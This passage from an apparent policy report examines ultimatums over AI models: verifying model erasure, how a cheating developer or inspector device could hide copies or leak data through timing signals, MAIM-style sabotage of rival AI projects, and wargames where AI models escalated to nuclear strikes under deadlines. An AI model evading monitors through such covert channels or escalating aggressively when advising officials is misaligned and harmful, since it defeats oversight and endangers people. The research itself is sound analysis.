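| 90 minutes | That public access has closed, and perhaps that a few prepared machines have empty working memory | Whether staff still use the model, and whether copies exist |
| 3 days | That selected machines are empty, disks included, and that a delivered model matches saved answers | Whether there are copies on other machines |
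| 6 months | What staff say in interviews, and where many of the declared chips are | Whether there are undeclared chips or small hidden copies |
| 3 years | How most large groups of chips are being used, if the new hardware works | Whether someone copied the weights before monitoring began |

The first two rows assume that the developer cooperates, and the second also assumes that inspectors can get into the building. Negotiating that access between rival states could easily take longer than the inspection.

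A 90-minute deadline suits a government that is worried about what the public can do with a model, because officials can see for themselves when it is no longer available, as they could with Fable 5 in June 2026. The same deadline is almost useless against a developer that wants to keep the model, because officials can verify so little in that time. A shorter deadline wouldn't prevent copying, since a fast link can copy the model in less than a minute. A longer one gives a cheating developer more time to hide the copy well, for instance by sending a drive abroad, but it also gives inspectors their first real chance to check anything.

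Splitting the deadline, with a pause first and a final choice later, would also leave time for verification. The developer could close public access within hours and wipe named machines within a week, and chip inspections could continue after that. Installing network taps and registering hashes before any dispute would help even more, because inspectors could then review months of records instead of starting from nothing on the day of the ultimatum.

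### Could an inspector steal the model?

A developer may have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out, because the model's weights are valuable and an inspection could expose them to theft. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

An inspector can rule out more hidden work with more information than a power reading. With little beyond that reading, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule they designed to look like honest work hid at least 41%. When they assumed that the inspector could re-run the declared work under known conditions, and added other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that would still equal the work of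 590 chips.

But re-running the work requires the developer's code and weights. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures these could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons.

Cankaya's draft proposes a way for an inspector to check the work done on a group of chips without ever holding the model. Taps on the cables around the chips hash everything that passes. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the developer keeps the original data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer must load the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building. These computers re-run the work and report whether it followed the rules. The draft calls for at least three of them, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party, and no result is released unless the computers agree.

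The inspector's equipment is also a danger, because it might contain a hidden transmitter. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust. A simple glass splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the inspector's device sends, so the developer can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the device sent nothing else.

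Hashes alone do not stop someone from hiding a message, for example in the timing of signals. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to remove such hidden messages, and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Cankaya wants the whole system to be deployable in weeks or months, but nobody has yet met this goal.

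A dishonest device could still leak one bit of information each time it faked a fault, so under the draft, the two sides would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. Nobody could steal a terabyte of weights this way, because it would take eight trillion faults, but a 256-bit encryption key is a more realistic target. A hash that fails to match might also come from a genuine fault, so a government that treats every mismatch as cheating could punish an innocent developer.

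How much a developer has to reveal depends on what it has been told to do. In a handover, the demanding side gets the weights anyway, so the developer mainly has to protect its other secrets. If the model goes to a custodian, the developer has to worry about theft by the custodian as well as by inspectors. Proving erasure reveals the least, because the inspector receives only answers about random data. Even then, the developer has to say which machines held the model, and it may not want a rival to know where its next model is likely to be stored.

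## Could a state make such a demand of a rival's AI project?

A government that cannot inspect a rival's data centres might threaten to wreck them. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

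### What MAIM proposes

MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning behind MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. No promise of peaceful use would reassure those rivals. They would also worry about an accident, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would threaten everyone.

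The danger would grow fastest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A lead of a few months may matter little today, but a developer that could do ten years of research in those months might get too far ahead for rivals to catch up.

MAIM assumes that states would act before a rival achieved dominance through AI. They would start with espionage, then use cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally attack data centres physically. A state that expected this would have less reason to try for dominance.

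The proposal also includes measures to keep the threats from causing a war. States would discuss which AI projects they consider intolerable and agree on graduated responses, so that a minor act of sabotage is not mistaken for the start of an invasion. They would let each other verify how their data centres are used, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

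Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it strikes first to stop a rival's AI project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that the Cold War rivals avoided direct war because neither could gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two doctrines work differently, and say that critics should therefore stop judging MAIM by the standards of MAD.

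### From a standing threat to an ultimatum

MAIM is mainly deterrence, since it is a threat against certain projects in any state, with no deadline. It becomes an ultimatum when one state tells another to stop work at a particular data centre by a set date or lose the facility.

The state that is ahead could also make such a demand. *Contain and verify*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that building powerful AI first would not be enough to make the United States safe, and that it might also have to stop China from ever reaching a certain level of AI capability.

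An ultimatum that names a project and a date can't be anonymous, because the target needs to know who is making the demand. The state issuing it therefore gives up one advantage of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if that state never learns who was responsible.

They also defend vague limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Such vagueness may work for a standing threat, but a target with four days to comply has to know what to switch off.

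The warning also gives the target time to prepare and, if the project is nearly finished, a reason to hurry. Mazarr notes that a state could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first. In that case, a two-week deadline would not stop a project that was ten days from success.

### Finding the project and setting a limit

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could find a superintelligence project because it would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have weak security. Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers may learn to spread the work over many sites or conceal it. Even if a rival can see a project, it may be unable to tell how dangerous the project is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the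 Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree widely about who is ahead.

Finding the building is probably easier than telling what the computers inside are doing. An intelligence recursion would consist largely of existing models doing research on the same kinds of chips used to serve customers. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. MAIM's clearest limit therefore applies to an activity that is especially hard to observe from outside. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the recursion if it also involved large training runs, as it probably would.

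Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could agree on where the limit lies. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a developer can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on its own would clearly justify disruption. Cases just short of that are harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. If human engineers still approve one change in a thousand, a government could argue that its project is not fully autonomous.

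The limit also has to leave time to act. David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Suppose it takes six months, and a rival spends two months detecting it, one month confirming the evidence and one month waiting for its deadline to expire. That leaves two months for an attack and a second attempt if the first fails. If the recursion takes six weeks, it will be over before the rival detects it.

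Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment of danger. He also thinks new discoveries will still take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, an ultimatum would rarely be urgent enough to justify the risk. This disagreement about speed underlies much of the argument over MAIM, because a slow transition leaves time for other responses that a fast one may not.

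### Could an attack stop the project?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller made an early critique of MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr has since restated its main points, including that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target could rebuild destroyed data centres or move the work elsewhere.

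Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an attacker has other options. They say the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it only slows a project or makes its owner spend money on defence.

The odds that sabotage succeeds depend heavily on whether the model already exists. Suppose a project uses ten sites, and an attack on each has an independent 90% chance of success. If a training run needs all ten sites to work together, the attacker only has to knock out one to interrupt it, and is almost certain to manage that. If the model is finished and each site holds a copy, the attacker has to destroy all ten, which has about a 35% chance of success (0.9^10). A threat of sabotage therefore suits a demand to halt training much better than a demand to give up a finished model.

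Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The Iranian case shows that states sometimes attack a rival's technology before it is ready. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and enriched uranium is much harder to copy than a file.

### Would the target believe the threat?

A state that threatens to attack data centres has to consider how the target might respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear war. If American leaders expected that, they could ignore a Chinese ultimatum.

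Katzke and Futerman give reasons to take the threat seriously. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to cancel out its nuclear deterrent might see a limited attack as the smaller risk. It could use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that neither side would want to escalate. They argue that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, can't see the project or think they can win the race themselves. By this reasoning, the most believable threat would come from a state that is frightened and far behind in the race. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as a country that might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

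Rehman and colleagues argue that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as by suffering the attack, because it loses the programme either way. In the earlier inequality, if both losses are 100 and the target puts the chance of an attack at 70%, it expects to lose 70 by refusing and 100 by complying. If it were certain of an attack, it would expect to lose 100 either way, so it would still have no reason to comply.

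Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still steer a rival towards less risky methods. If the rival fortifies its project and rejects every request for talks, other states at least learn what it intends. These points are a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but they don't show that an ultimatum would make a determined rival stop.

A narrower demand might succeed. Suppose the demanding side asks the target only to stop using AI to automate research, and lets it keep its data centres and existing models. If the target loses 40 by stopping and another 18 from the fear of further demands, its total loss from complying is 58. An attack that also destroys the data centres would still mean a loss of 100. At a 70% chance of attack, the expected loss from refusing is 70, so the target should comply.

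Other governments' reactions matter too, and a state that carried out its threat now could expect little support from anyone else. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a state seeking total dominance. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people see training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that view to change as officials come to understand superintelligence.

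### What happens to a target that stops?

A target that complies needs the usual assurance that it won't be attacked anyway, and it also needs to know what the demanding state will do with its own AI. If China stops and the United States continues, China has given up its project and made it easier for the United States to win.

MAIM makes it harder for the side making the demand to reassure its target. Hendrycks and Khoja start from the claim that states can't trust a rival's promises about how it would use superintelligence. If so, the target can't trust the demanding side's promises either. To reassure the target, the demanding side would have to stop its own AI project too, or let the target see and disrupt it.

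In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think that trust is worth more effort. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it became able to. They present this mainly as a way to keep frightened rivals from attacking, but it is equally relevant to a rival that has just agreed to stop.

They identify two difficulties. The first is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, in which a state that could dominate the world might gain so much by breaking its promise that no ordinary penalty would matter. The usual penalties also look weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. The second is that intentions change. A president may be sincere, but the next one may not be, and great power could alter anyone's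 aims.

Costly signals and what Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees" can each address part of this. Such guarantees would make an attack on other countries' survival very difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how AI models behave, and using hardware to deny AI systems certain capabilities. They concede that credible restraint would be hard to achieve if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power.

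Real rivals would be less certain, which makes the task easier. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give any country such power, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first and an 80% chance that it would then use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance that all three happen. If the rival would attack at anything above 20%, the United States could prevent this by persuading it to lower its estimate of the third chance from 80% to 65%. If the rival were sure of the first two, the United States would have to bring that estimate down to 20%.

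### Agreeing on the terms in advance

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would settle many of these questions before a crisis. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely. Members could not use more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model, and would need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²². Several well-known models from 2025 took slightly more than the upper limit. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods have cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Without that restriction, in two years a training run at the limit could match one that needs nine times as many calculations today.

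The treaty sets out what happens when one member suspects another:

| Step | Time allowed or condition |
| --- | --- |
| The accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours |
| It explains itself | 5 days |
| The Executive Council orders an inspection | No fixed time, and all council members must agree |
| The accused state opens the site | 24 hours |
| The council finds a violation | It can require more monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" |

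Protective actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. Except in an emergency, they are meant as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that takes them has to name its targets, say publicly what would make it stop, and stop once that happens. It may not use them to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

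The target of an ultimatum under this treaty would have accepted most of the ultimatum's terms years earlier. It would know what it had to stop, how long it had to comply and what would end the attack. Its leaders could tell their public that they were following a rule that also binds their rival. Complying would not give the rival the lead, because the rival would have to observe the same limits on its own training.

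The treaty is weaker between the United States and China, the two states that matter most. They would be the council's only members at first, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still act on evidence it considered credible, and the council would review the action afterwards. One side would then be deciding for itself whether to act, much as under MAIM. A nuclear power is also unlikely to honour a promise not to retaliate while missiles are hitting its data centres.

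A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, and it would remain subject to protective actions. States that never joined would also be subject to these actions without having agreed to any of the rules, so a coalition demand on them would be an ordinary ultimatum backed by more countries.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and suggest building up to it in stages. Even an early stage could improve an ultimatum if it settled what counts as a violation and how quickly an accused state must answer.

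### Would both sides rather stop?

A threat would be unnecessary if each state wanted to halt for its own reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when that would be true. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The catastrophe would harm both states, whichever caused it.

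In a simplified version with invented odds, a state's choice whether to race depends on C, the harm from a catastrophe. Two equally capable states each value a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 0. If both race or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning.

| What the rival does | Value of pausing | Value of racing | Pausing is better if |
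| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses | 0.5 | 0.765 − 0.135C | C is above about 2 |
| Races | 0.1 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C | C is above about 22 |

If a catastrophe is less than twice as bad as victory is good, both states race. If it is more than 22 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to do what the other does, so each would pause if it were confident that the other would too.

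An ultimatum adds little in this middle range. A state that would stop if its rival did needs evidence that the rival will stop, and a threat from that rival may suggest bad faith. Pressure would make more sense in another situation Roussel and colleagues describe, where the leading state prefers to pause but the trailing state sees a chance to overtake it.

The model probably makes pausing look better than it would be, because a state that pauses in it runs no risk of causing a catastrophe and can still win later. That sounds more like slow, careful development than a ban. Roussel and colleagues say the range of conditions for a mutual halt currently appears limited, though they think rising public and expert concern is widening it. A game-theory report from RAND similarly suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until states share an understanding of the risks and have a way to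 coordinate.

Some analysts reject the idea of a halt altogether. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and does not suit treaties that count and cap weapons, and that China, which is behind in advanced models and chips, would gain if others slowed down while it caught up. The second objection is serious if nobody can verify the pause, but weaker if both sides can, since China would then have to stop too.

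### Living with a rival's project

A state could also let the rival continue and prepare for the consequences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people across most mental tasks. The United States would make its own AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race to AGI.

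In Mazarr's version, the United States and China would also formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. They would back the pledge with better intelligence, continued investment and stronger protection for society. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the pledge to be enough by itself.

These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether a country should protect its data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry so that nobody can expect to disable it. Under MAIM, the same work could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and a rival might issue an ultimatum while it still could. A country could reduce this danger by hardening its data centres gradually and letting the rival see some of what the data centres do.

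Riding out the transition avoids the risk of starting a war over uncertain evidence. It is most attractive if Mazarr is right that the transition will be gradual, because each side would have time to respond to what the other built. It is less useful if a recursion suddenly puts one state far ahead. Resilience also does little to stop a rival from losing control of a superintelligence that could harm everyone.

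### How the options look to a nuclear-armed target

Suppose a nuclear-armed state leads in AI and believes that its model will decide its future security. It values keeping the lead at 100, equality with its rival at 50, being attacked at 10 and domination by its rival at 0. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that refusal will bring an attack, the expected value of refusing is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46.

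| Option | If the demanding side keeps its promises | If it breaks them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disable the model and delete every copy | Neither side has such a model: 50 | The rival builds its own: 0 |
| Transfer the only copy to a custodian | Neither side can use it: 50 | The rival gets it from the custodian: 0 |
| Hand over a copy and keep one | Both sides have it: 50 | The rival makes further demands or attacks: 20 |
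| Hand over the only copy | The target depends on its rival's goodwill: 20 | The rival dominates: 0 |

The target would disable the model only if it were at least 92% sure that the demanding side would keep its promises. Keeping a copy in storage would lower that figure, because the target could restart the model if its rival cheated.

Transfer requires the same level of trust in this example, but the target must also trust the custodian. A small neutral country holding such a model would be under enormous pressure from both sides, and might be tempted to use it. The two states could encrypt the model and each keep part of the key, so that neither could open it alone. They might do better to transfer chips, which nobody can copy in seconds. Under the draft treaty, the verified surrender of chips is one of the things that ends a protective action.

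Handing over the only copy is worse than refusing, even if the demanding side can be trusted completely. A target that hands over a copy and keeps one needs about 87% confidence, slightly less than it needs to disable the model, because it still has the model if things go wrong. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, similarly described stealing a model's weights as arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between states. But sharing a model would not help a government that fears losing control of it, because two states could then make the same mistake.

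The target's nuclear weapons make an attack less likely, which makes all four options less attractive. In this example, if the target puts the chance of an attack below about 56%, refusing is worth more than 50, and it will reject every option even if it trusts the demanding side completely.

These results depend on the target believing that the model will determine its security. James Fearon, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If the target agreed with him, it might value the lead at only 60 and being behind at 40. Refusing would then be worth 30, so the target would disable the model even if it expected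 its rival to break every promise. But if the demanding side also agreed with Fearon, it would have much less reason to issue the ultimatum.

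## What have crisis simulations shown about deadlines?

Simulations let researchers watch players make the kinds of choices that rival states would face if one gave the other a demand with a deadline. In one recent experiment, AI models played through crises, some with deadlines and some without.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

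On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

The models chose from a list of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ran from diplomatic protest to nuclear war. Payne gave every action a score, which the models could not see. All-out conventional war scored 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, a nuclear threat against major cities 850, and nuclear attack on the capital and population centres 1,000. In general, the side that took the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. Nuclear moves also carried a 5% to 15% chance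 of an accident that pushed the action further up the list, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory then won. In one scenario, the two states competed for a mining concession that would go entirely to the side ahead after turn 15.

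| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. The average actions of Claude and Gemini hardly changed. Claude won less often under a deadline mainly because it lost all three deadline games against GPT-5.2 but won all three open-ended ones. Since only one model changed greatly, the experiment doesn't show that deadlines make AI models aggressive in general.

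GPT-5.2's written reasoning suggests why it changed. It was behind on the last turn of a mining game, and it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. It then launched a tactical nuclear strike, the kind of gamble that prospect theory predicts, and won.

GPT-5.2's opponents failed to anticipate how its behavior would change near the deadline. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to winning. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a recent nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won the game. A government could make a similar mistake if it predicts how a developer will react to a deadline from how the developer behaved when it had plenty of time.

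Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training rewarded answers that people rated as harmless, which made the model reluctant to escalate until defeat was otherwise certain. He cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. GPT-5.2 seems to have stayed somewhat reluctant even under a deadline, because it never chose all-out nuclear war. Twice, an accident turned its lesser nuclear move into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game.

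### Did threats bring compliance?

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents moved to a milder action on the next turn 27% of the time, and otherwise stayed at the same level or escalated.

Nuclear moves were no more effective. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which include threats and demonstrations. For actions at or above the level of a tactical strike, Payne reports 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. He concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The 73% figure does not quite establish this, because it counts opponents that merely carried on as well as those that escalated.

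Following through on threats made little difference to how opponents immediately responded. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the 285 threats and often did less than it had threatened. Claude issued 34 and matched its actions to them more closely. Claude's opponents stepped down 29% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2's.

Stepping down also fell far short of complying. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. The 27% is therefore not comparable with Sechser's 41.4% for real threats, which counts only full compliance.

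The game's rules help explain the absence of concessions. A player that conceded while its opponent pressed on would generally lose territory and move closer to defeat, and nothing bound the opponent to stop there. The target of an ultimatum, by contrast, can hope that complying will spare it the punishment.

### Was it the deadline or the game?

Payne's scenario imposed deadlines on both sides equally, so they were not ultimatums from one player to another. When time ran out, the side with less territory lost, whether or not it had refused anything. A losing player therefore had a strong reason to take a wild risk on the last turn. A developer facing an ultimatum may have a safer choice, since it can comply.

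The deadline scenarios also differed from the others in ways unrelated to time. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another included a description of the destruction of the player's regime and the advice that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadlines' effect from that of the rest of the story, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadlines as the cause. The mining games partly support him, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in them even though its state's survival was not at stake. But the mining scenario had a winner-takes-all prize as well as a time limit, and either could have caused the change.

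A smaller wargame suggests that a player's goal may matter a great deal. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players lead Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, played three versions.

| Version | What changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
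| First | Players set their own aims | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
| Second | Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Third | Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear weapons used |

League and Dawson suspect that AI players escalate because of the objectives they are given in a game, not because of a built-in disposition. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training data full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves, while his models had to pick from a list of 30 actions, 21 of them escalatory.

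This could change how one reads the deadline effect, because a scenario that awards victory to whoever holds more territory on turn 15 gives players a clear objective as well as a time limit. GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to the clearer objective. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying who sets the goals and whether players choose from a list. Adding a deadline to half of those runs would take little extra effort and would help separate the effect of the time limit from that of the objective.

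### What can AI players reveal about human leaders?

Games between AI models are poor evidence of how often human leaders would escalate. League and Dawson agree with Panda and Reddie that such games reveal much more about the models than about people. Payne cites an earlier study of a simulated US-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. He suggests models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

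More runs would not fix this, because a thousand games with one model only measure that model more precisely, including whatever bias it has. Some of the model's moves may not be responses to the game. When League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. There has also been no real nuclear war between two powers to compare the results with.

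AI players are still useful for finding ideas to test on people, because researchers can run hundreds of games in hours and change one detail at a time. One idea worth testing is that past restraint is a poor guide to how people will behave under a deadline. The games also matter if officials or executives ask an AI model for advice during a crisis. If that model behaves like GPT-5.2, its advice could become much more aggressive once someone mentions a deadline, and the people relying on it might not expect the change.

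Human players have their own biases. League and Dawson point out that wargames encourage people to act when real leaders might wait.

### Exercises with human officials

Most exercises about AI crises have asked people to discuss what a government should do. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about possible AI futures, and stressed the destabilising effects of AI races. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and focus on a single crisis. In a typical one, 10 to 16 people play members of the National Security Council and spend two hours advising the US president on a crisis that changes halfway through.

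Girven, writing for the RAND team, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, so the reports list what players discussed and wanted but don't estimate how often a given policy would work.

Two of the RAND scenarios are especially relevant. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, a scenario about a race with China. A second report with the same main title (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers Robot Insurgency, about a cyberattack of unknown origin. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise that RAND's European branch ran about a dangerous commercial model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding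 to the Unknown* (2025) recounts an exercise at a symposium in Washington in April 2025.

| Exercise | Players | First stage | Later development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Moonshots, 6 runs | Participants advising the US president | US intelligence reports a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months | A US company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support |
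| Robot Insurgency, 4 runs | 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles | A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls |
| European exercises, 3 runs | 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, playing cabinet members | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | A rival model with similar abilities appears, with weights that anyone can download |
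| Institute for Security and Technology, 1 run | Symposium participants playing US agencies and foreign governments, including China's | An AI lab may have lost control of a system | There are signs of foreign interference, and China may have AGI |

### Claims that nobody could check

Players in all four exercises had to act on information they could not confirm. In Two Moonshots, they had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the American company's announcement. Their advice depended on what they thought AGI would bring. Players who thought whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China, while those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

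European officials had no reliable way to test the dangerous model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them, and the developer had an interest in playing down the danger. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials wanted independent experts, and saw public funding and government contracts as ways to get more information out of companies. Using funding and contracts this way is milder than an ultimatum, and a government could start doing it long before a crisis.

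In Robot Insurgency, a wrong guess about who was behind the cyberattack could have made the crisis much worse. Players who blamed China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise in case China moved against Taiwan next. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted China's help to lock down computer networks at once. Smith and colleagues note that the United States could hardly do both. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted a private channel to China that had been set up before the crisis.

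The Institute for Security and Technology's players similarly struggled to judge whether the intelligence was right and what response would be proportionate. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the situations they had faced. The institute describes the players' difficulties in general terms and does not list their decisions, so its exercise is the weakest evidence of the four.

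### How much time did players think they had?

The players often created time pressure themselves. In Two Moonshots, players' estimates of how long the government had to respond depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required cutting short the government's normal procedures. In Robot Insurgency, the possibility of further attacks similarly made players lean towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

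A government that believes it is running out of time might set another party a short deadline. If that belief rests on a disputed definition of AGI, officials could issue a 90-minute ultimatum that even their own experts would not agree was urgent.

The European officials instead lost time debating whether the cyberattacks amounted to a national crisis. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as one. They also found international negotiations too slow to help once the crisis had begun.

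### Did anyone issue an ultimatum?

None of the published recommendations from the four exercises is an ultimatum to a developer or a rival state. Players in Two Moonshots often preferred to help American developers through investment, looser energy rules and access to government data. Some wanted to counter China's progress, but Predd and colleagues do not describe any demand that China stop.

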